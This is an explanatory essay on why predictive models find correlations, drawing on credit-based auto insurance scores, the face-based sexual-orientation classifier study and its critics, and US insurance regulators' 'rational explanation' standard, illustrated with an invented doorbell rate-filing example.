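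Another suspicion was that the scores stood in for race or income. African Americans and Hispanics had lower scores on average, and using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African American drivers by 10%. But the scores still correlated strongly with claims when the FTC accounted for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, and they also predicted claims within each ethnic group. The FTC attributed only 1.1 percentage points of the 10% to the scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity. Income is harder to rule out, because the FTC knew the typical income of a driver's neighbourhood but not the driver's own.

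The FTC concluded that there was too little evidence to judge which of the proposed explanations, if any, was right.

### A common cause in temperament

Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden made the most developed proposal. According to Insurance Journal (2004), Brockett had already found the correlation between credit history and claims in a study for the Texas legislature, and wanted to explore with Golden why it existed. In *Biological and Psychobehavioral Correlates of Credit Scores and Automobile Insurance Losses* (2007), they proposed that a person's psychological and biological make-up affects both their credit score and their insurance losses. People who seek strong sensations, for instance, may take more risks with money and on the road.

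This hypothesis is reasonable and draws on independent research on risk-taking, but it was proposed after the correlation was found. The FTC also noted that many of the studies it relies on looked at only one area of life, so findings about money and findings about driving had to be combined from separate groups of people. A proper test would measure temperament, credit record and claims in the same drivers, and check whether the correlation between credit and claims shrinks when temperament is held fixed.

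Temperament would also have to be strong enough to explain the correlation. Drivers in the lowest group were about 1.7 times as likely to have a property damage claim as those in the highest, so the E-value for temperament as the sole explanation is about 2.8.

Later data support part of the explanation. United Policyholders' *Insurers say data shows low credit scores predict risky driver behaviors* describes a white paper from an insurers' trade association, which used records from tracking devices in cars between January 2017 and June 2019. Drivers with low credit scores were more likely to brake and accelerate hard. The idea that these people drive differently is much older than the data, so the finding counts as a successful prediction, though it comes from an organisation with an interest in the answer. It suggests that they differ in how they drive, and not only in how often they file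 claims. It doesn't show that temperament is the cause, because a driver who is worried about money or commutes through heavy traffic might also brake hard.

### Why policymakers wanted a reason

Consumer groups thought that insurers should have to show a connection between credit and driving before using credit scores. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that insurers could otherwise base prices on any characteristic, such as hair colour. This demand is a weak safeguard against coincidence, because a false finding about hair colour would fail a test on new customers whether or not anyone could explain it. But many people who asked for a reason weren't worried about coincidence.

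*The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat, examines the policy debates over credit-based insurance scores, drawing on more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. Insurers argued that the scores were fair because they predicted claims. Michael Miller, an actuary, told a Florida hearing in 2009 that nobody could know why any rating factor was correlated with claims, so requiring proof would rule out all of them. Kiviat found that most regulators and legislators wanted a believable causal account rather than proof, so that they could decide whether people with low scores deserved to pay more.

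Policymakers heard two main explanations for why people who miss debt payments also make more insurance claims. The industry said that irresponsible people neglect both their debts and their driving. The other explanation was that people with low incomes miss payments and also have to claim for damage that richer people would pay for themselves. Policymakers were generally willing to let insurers charge people more for being irresponsible, but many objected to charging people more for being poor.

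Some of the predictors seemed unfair to policymakers even though they worked. For example, people with blank entries in their credit files filed more claims, but the entries were blank because lenders had failed to report the figures. Many states made exceptions instead of banning the scores. Twenty-nine states adopted at least part of a model law under which insurers should make allowances for events such as serious illness, divorce and the death of a spouse.

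These are good reasons to want an explanation, but they can distort judgements about which explanation is true. Whether a common cause makes drivers look blameworthy doesn't affect whether it produces the correlation. The public also doesn't judge fairness by predictive power alone. In a national survey for *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat found that Americans drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that all of them predicted claims or loan defaults. State regulators have since made the request for a believable explanation a formal standard, the "rational explanation".

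### Faces and prenatal hormones

In the credit case, the proposed common cause lacked direct evidence. In another well-known case, critics offered a rival explanation for the same data.

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study in 2018 of whether a model could tell people's sexual orientation from their photographs. They took 35,326 pictures of white Americans from a dating website, used a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a simple model on those numbers. When the model compared a photograph of a gay man with one of a heterosexual man, it identified which was which 81% of the time. For women the figure was 74%. Human judges managed 61% and 54%. With five photographs of each person, the model reached 91% and 83%. (These figures describe choices within a pair. In the general population, where most people are heterosexual, many of the people whom the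 model labelled gay would not be.)

Wang and Kosinski linked their results to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that a fetus's exposure to male sex hormones influences both the shape of the face and later sexual orientation. The hormones would then be a common cause of both. The theory predates the study and implies that gay men's faces are more feminine than average and lesbians' faces more masculine, which is what the researchers reported. They wrote that their results gave the theory "strong support". The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes this passage and disputes the claim.

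So this explanation, unlike Brockett and Golden's, made its prediction in advance. But a successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories predicted something else. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the model could be using make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, so a habit of holding the camera low could look like a difference in bone structure. This account doesn't require a common cause in the womb, because people's orientation influences how they present themselves, especially on a dating website, where they want to attract a particular group.

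Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* summarises a survey in which answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about personal presentation predicted sexual orientation almost as well as the study's AI model did. The survey shows that presentation carries enough information to explain much of the model's success, though not that the model used it.

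The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West accepted the accuracy figures, but they argue on their site Calling Bullshit that the study supports neither the hormonal explanation nor the claim that the model detects features people can't see. A model could outperform people by combining the same visible clues more consistently.

Later tests confirmed the correlation. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, collected 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, and a similar model scored 68% for men and 77% for women on them. Changing a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle made little difference to the predictions, and head angle wasn't correlated with orientation in these photographs, which counts against part of the rival explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still scored 63% and 72%. Blurring removes the fine shape of the face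 and leaves mostly brightness and colour. Much of the information therefore doesn't depend on the facial details that the hormone theory is about. Leuner left open how much of the correlation was due to face shape and how much to grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

In their *Author Note*, last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang count this study and another from 2022 as successful replications. They are right about the correlation, but finding it again on another dating website does little to support hormones over grooming as the explanation, since either would produce the same result there. A better test would use photographs that a researcher took of everybody in the same light and pose, without make-up.

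If the model used bone structure, it should work on any clear photograph from any country or decade, but if it used presentation, it could fail when fashions change or in places where gay people hide their orientation for safety. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object more generally that such studies remove the social context that gives the measurements their meaning.

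### Do we need to understand a prediction?

Selbst and Barocas argue that people expect too much from their intuition about models. They distinguish a model that is too complicated to follow from one whose rules are clear but strange. Simplifying a model solves only the first problem. We may see that it gives weight to a certain feature and still not know why that feature should matter.

Intuition can catch a model's mistakes. In one study, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The correlation was real, but it arose because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and received more intensive care there. Knowing this showed that the correlation would fail if a hospital relied on the model to send these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

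But suppose the model had linked survival to a history of skin cancer. A doctor would have no ready explanation, but it would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for that reason alone. Selbst and Barocas discuss a real example: employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company that found the pattern suggested that such people make active, informed choices. That may be right, but the pattern would be just as useful if the reason were one nobody had thought of.

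Some legal scholars want to restrict models to features with an intuitive link to the outcome, at least when a model disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas reply that this would exclude valid but unintuitive discoveries, which are a large part of why people use machine learning, and allow false ones that fit what people already believe. They recommend that developers document choices such as what the model should predict and which data to collect, so that others can judge whether they were justified. These records could reveal a selection effect, but they wouldn't by themselves explain a correlation in the outside world.

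The philosopher Emily Sullivan asks a different question: when can a model help us understand its subject? Sullivan argues that the complexity of a neural network is not the main obstacle. What matters is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally hard to follow:

| Network | Evidence for the link |
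|---|---|
| Detects skin cancer from photographs of moles | Extensive: doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is a sign of cancer |
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records | Partial: some entries reflect the disease, others the doctor's decision to order a test |
| Wang and Kosinski's face model | Weak: grooming and photographic habits could explain the result |

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained Deep Patient on the records of about 700,000 people. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is a poor indicator of who has it. If they were right, the model relied partly on doctors' suspicions when predicting other diseases. It could still be accurate, but we would learn less from it about how those diseases develop.

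Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much such models can explain. Jensen argues that a model can be well grounded in data and still leave us ignorant of the causal mechanism behind the relationships it has found, a problem he calls "mechanism uncertainty". On this view, the face model's accuracy may be genuine, but we don't know how orientation and appearance come to be related.

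Selbst and Barocas are right that a good test on new data is better evidence of a valid pattern than a good story. An insurer that keeps selling to similar drivers, and compares its predictions with their claims every year, doesn't need to know why credit scores work. Knowing why matters more when conditions change. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some lenders cut their customers' credit limits as a precaution. Those customers were then using a larger share of their available credit, so their scores fell even if they had borrowed and repaid as before. How insurers should have responded depends on why the scores predict claims, and two explanations had seemed plausible for years. If the scores reflect prudence, an insurer should have ignored the drop, since the customers were as prudent as ever. If they predict claims because money worries distract drivers, an insurer had reason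 to take the drop into account, since losing access to credit might have made some of these customers more likely to crash.

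## What insurance regulators ask developers to show

Insurance regulators in the United States have to decide whether insurers may use features such as credit scores to set prices, even though nobody has yet discovered why credit scores predict claims. Since 2020, regulators have had written guidance on what sort of reason to ask for.

US states regulate most insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer sends the state a rate filing with its proposed prices and the evidence for them. State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Regulators consider it unfairly discriminatory to charge two customers different prices for the same cover when they present the same risk. Most models used to price car and home insurance are generalised linear models, which typically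 multiply a base price by a factor for each feature, such as 1.2 for an old house.

### The rational explanation

The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper for state regulators, introduced the "rational explanation", a plausible account of how a feature connects to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to the risk of a loss. The explanation should be easy for a consumer or other educated layperson to understand. It doesn't have to strictly prove that the feature causes losses, but it should give enough confidence that the feature is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

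The NAIC gives two reasons for wanting such an explanation. A regulator who has approved a feature may have to defend it to a customer, a legislator or the press. An explanation can also make the regulator more confident that a correlation is neither "spurious" nor short-lived, and that it would also appear outside the insurer's own data. The NAIC must be using "spurious" in its everyday sense, because it accepts features that don't cause losses.

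An explanation for a correlation is weak evidence that it didn't arise by chance, since people can explain chance results too. It is more useful for judging whether the correlation is temporary, because the regulator can use it to identify what would have to stay the same for the correlation to last. Whether it reveals that the correlation is limited to the insurer's data depends on what the explanation is about. An explanation about drivers in general, for example, can't show that the correlation arose from the way the insurer chose its customers.

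In the NAIC's example, an insurer that uses murder or theft figures to predict wind damage should support that choice and give a rational explanation for it. The insurer could probably explain that in districts where people have little money for upkeep, crime may be higher and roofs may be in worse repair. Poverty would then be the common cause, and crime would predict wind damage only where it occurred alongside neglected roofs. This explanation is useful mainly because it suggests a test. A regulator could ask why the insurer doesn't use the condition of the roof instead, and whether the crime figures still improve the predictions once the model includes roof condition.

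The insurer must also explain the direction of the correlation, including why an increase in the feature should raise or lower losses. The NAIC tells regulators that possible causation may be relevant but that proving it is "neither practical nor expected". If the insurer can't give an explanation, the regulator may look at the feature more closely, but the NAIC doesn't recommend automatic rejection.

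### How much weight reviewers give it

The white paper assigns each piece of information a level based on when a reviewer needs it. Reviewers need level 1 information to begin a review, and level 2 information to continue it for all but the most basic models. Reviewers normally request level 3 only if they still have concerns, and level 4 only if those concerns are serious.

The NAIC (2025) has since drafted a manual for its own staff, who review models when a state asks them to. The staff don't recommend whether the state should accept a model. The manual includes checklists of what a regulator should collect from the insurer first, divided into "essential" and "sometimes needed" information. The table compares the white paper with the June 2025 draft of the checklist for models built from decision trees:

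| Information | White paper | Draft checklist |
|---|---|---|
| How the insurer selected its features | Level 1 | Essential |
| How it tested the model's stability | Level 2 | Essential |
| A rational explanation for each feature | Level 3 | Essential |
| The features it tried and dropped | Level 4 | Sometimes needed |

So the explanation has become more important, at least for this kind of model and for regression models that penalise large weights. (The white paper isn't entirely consistent, because it also assigns level 2 to a similar account of how each feature relates to the risk of loss.) After insurers commented on the manual, state regulators revised it and adopted it on 4 November 2025, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025).

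The last row of the table is harder to defend, because the white paper itself explains why the dropped features matter. If an insurer tested 1,000 similar features and kept the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001, the result would be far weaker evidence than if it had tested only that one. The insurer may mention how many features it tried when it describes its selection process, but the list a reviewer would need to check that number is optional. The white paper treats an explanation for the correlation as essential, even though one is easy to invent.

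The draft checklist for neural networks doesn't require rational explanations, presumably because many of these networks process photographs, such as aerial pictures of roofs, and have no list of named features to explain. Instead, the insurer must supply attribution plots for networks that use ordinary columns of data and heat maps for those that use images. The insurer must also comment on the ten images with the worst scores and, where these apply, on ten false alarms and ten misses.

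Heat maps don't show what clue a network used, so other items on the list may be more revealing. The insurer has to state in which seasons the images were taken and whether the data in use will come from the same source as the training data. It should also say whether it compared the network's output with an independent report, such as a roof inspection. It's clear why damaged roofs lead to claims, but a network meant to detect damage may instead detect something that accompanied it in the training images. An inspection checks for this directly.

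### Stricter and looser rules

Colorado considered a much stricter rule in Senate Bill 21-169, introduced in March 2021, which would have required insurers to show that their external data, algorithms and predictive models had a direct causal relationship to losses. Legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the bill in July (American Academy of Actuaries, *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation*, 2022). The final law prohibits insurers from using such data and models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other listed traits. It regulates a model's effects on these groups rather than the reason a feature predicts losses.

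The Academy, a professional association, argues that a causal requirement could in practice have ruled out all external data and predictive models. It would be hard to prove that even driving experience, which regulators have long accepted, reduces accidents. A discount for taking a driving course might also have disappeared. But the discount could be accurate even if the course doesn't make anyone safer, as long as careful drivers are more likely to take it.

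Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, also have their own rules. Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, adopted in 2005, they should choose features related to expected outcomes. They can show this relationship through a correlation between the feature and actual or reasonably anticipated experience, and they don't have to establish cause and effect.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2024) is a draft revision that would set a stricter standard. The board approved it in September 2023 and published it for comment the following January. Under the draft, an actuary should have a rational explanation that the relationship is "not obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". The wording closely follows the NAIC's, and again the actuary needn't demonstrate causation. However, actuaries may use professional judgment to select features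 when clear evidence of a consistent relationship is lacking, so an actuary with a plausible explanation might not need much data. The draft also lists the chosen features among the things to disclose in a report, but not the explanations for them, so other people might not be able to examine the reasons.

The revision of Standard No. 12 doesn't appear to be final yet, so the 2005 version still seems to apply. A task force was still working on the revision in 2025, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and it was still on the board's list of *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* in June 2026. That list was partly out of date, because it also included a revision of Standard No. 7 that the board had adopted in December 2025. However, the board's home page had no news of Standard No. 12 in September 2026.

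### Objections from insurers and actuaries

Insurers objected mostly to how much detail the manual requires. In a July 2025 letter, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write about two thirds of US property and casualty insurance, called the checklists overly prescriptive. It wanted them to focus on how insurers validate and use their models rather than on technical details of development. For instance, it said p-values aren't always a meaningful check because their usefulness depends on the size of the dataset. It also warned that regulators might use the information in ways that stopped premiums from matching risk.

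Insurers have a stronger argument based on the legal standards for approving rates. Those standards are about cost, and the NAIC states that its white paper can't change them. If a feature accurately separates customers who will cost more from those who will cost less, it is hard to argue that the resulting prices are unfairly discriminatory just because nobody can explain why the feature predicts cost. Rejecting the feature would make lower-cost customers subsidize higher-cost ones.

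This argument holds for features that have predicted losses well for years and will be used in the same way. But rates are supposed to match the losses of the coming policy period, while the insurer's evidence comes from past periods. Any good reason to think the correlation will last is therefore relevant to the legal test.

The American Academy of Actuaries also warns that people will judge explanations subjectively, because nobody has defined what makes an explanation good enough. It wants insurers and regulators to develop clear criteria together. The NAIC's white paper doesn't supply them, and it lists guidance for regulators who seek "a causal or rational explanation" among the topics outside its scope. Even if criteria emerge in practice, the public may not see them, because only regulators can read the confidential reports that NAIC staff write about models. Allstate, a large insurer,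 asked to see the reports on its own filings so that it could improve future filings.

The Academy's suggestions show how difficult it would be to write such criteria. The Academy proposes that regulators set a minimum correlation between each feature and losses, and says this correlation should generally be high. But individual claims are so unpredictable that even very useful features correlate only weakly with them. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 12% chance of a claim each year and the other half have a 6% chance. A feature that perfectly separated the two halves would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with claims.

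The Academy also uses "spurious" in two incompatible ways. It first describes a correlation as non-spurious if a common cause explains it. Later it gives an example from Europe, where the number of breeding pairs of storks in a country has a correlation of 0.62 with the number of births, but the correlation stops being statistically significant once the country's size is taken into account. The Academy calls this correlation spurious, even though size is a common cause, since larger countries have more storks and more babies. An insurer that followed this example could mistake a feature's correlation for a coincidence because a better measure of the same cause had made the feature redundant.

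### A doorbell in a rate filing

An invented example shows how far such a review can get. A developer at a home insurer finds that homes with a video doorbell make fewer claims for burst pipes. A doorbell can't stop a leak, so the developer proposes a common cause: people who keep an eye on their front door also look after their plumbing. These are the figures for one year:

| | Homes with a doorbell | Claims | Claims per 1,000 | Homes without | Claims | Claims per 1,000 |
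|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer houses | 30,000 | 270 | 9 | 80,000 | 800 | 10 |
| Older houses | 10,000 | 180 | 18 | 80,000 | 1,600 | 20 |
| All | 40,000 | 450 | 11.25 | 160,000 | 2,400 | 15 |

Homes with a doorbell make 25% fewer claims overall, but much of the difference is due to the age of the house. Three quarters of the homes with a doorbell are newer houses, compared with half of the others. Among houses of similar age, the difference is 10%. Since the insurer already charges less for newer houses, the developer proposes a factor of 0.9 for the doorbell.

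| The developer submits | The reviewer can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The source and definition of the doorbell data | Whether the records are accurate and include homes in this state | Whether homes in other states are similar enough to learn from |
| The selection process and the p-value | How many other features the developer tried | How much the search weakens the evidence |
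| Results on held-out data and by year | Whether the developer kept the held-out data out of training | Whether the correlation will last |
| The rational explanation | Whether it is clear and fits the direction | Whether it is true |

The 10% difference has a p-value of about 0.04. The NAIC says reviewers should question p-values above 0.05, so this one would pass. But it also says a stricter threshold may be appropriate if the insurer tried many features. If the developer had tried 50 unrelated features, the chance that at least one would have a p-value as low as the doorbell's is nearly 90%. The reviewer might therefore ask for another year of data. One more year might not be enough, because a real 10% difference would have a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time in a sample of this size. Combining several more years of data would be a much better test.

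The explanation easily meets the NAIC's definition because it describes real behaviour, anybody can understand it, and it fits the direction of the correlation. An explanation for the opposite result would have met the definition just as easily. For example, people might buy doorbells because they are often away, which leaves nobody at home to notice a leak.

To support the original explanation, the developer could look at other types of claim. Attentive owners should also have fewer kitchen fires, but not fewer lightning strikes. If homes with a doorbell had fewer claims of both kinds, the reason might be that their owners are less willing to claim. The NAIC doesn't ask for a check like this, although the reviewer would learn more from it than from the explanation alone.

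Even a true explanation could imply that the discount won't work for long. Once customers know about it, some will buy a doorbell just to get the lower price. If this doubles the number of doorbell owners in each age group of houses, and the new buyers are no more careful than the average household without a doorbell, the difference within each group will shrink from 10% to 5%. Following the Actuarial Standards Board's draft might not prevent this. Under the draft, actuaries should consider whether a feature can be determined objectively, but a feature can qualify either because it rests on verifiable facts or because people are unlikely to manipulate it. A doorbell could therefore qualify because it is easy to verify, even if people buy one just for the discount.

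The developer must also say what happens when the company that supplies the doorbell data has no record of a home. Many insurers put such customers in an "unknown" class with its own factor. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department complained about this practice at the NAIC meeting in November 2025. In one filing, the supplier had no score for 45% of the policies. In another, the proposed rate for an unknown territory was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one. A customer could end up in the unknown class because of a misspelled name or because the supplier's system was down when the insurer queried it.

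McKenney wants insurers to ask customers for the missing information or tell them it is missing, unless the unknown class is very small. If the class is very large, McKenney thinks the insurer shouldn't use the feature. Missouri's representative saw no need for the group to take further action, and Norman Niami of the insurers' association warned regulators against basing rules on extreme cases.

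A missing record can be informative. People who have just moved into a house may have no record yet, and they may also not know where to turn off the water. But a record can also be missing because the supplier's computer failed, which has nothing to do with the customer's pipes. If the insurer's data mix the two groups, the unknown class as a whole can still correlate with claims, even in held-out data. A reviewer who asks why these customers should cost more is more likely to notice that the explanation doesn't apply to those whose records are missing because of a computer failure.
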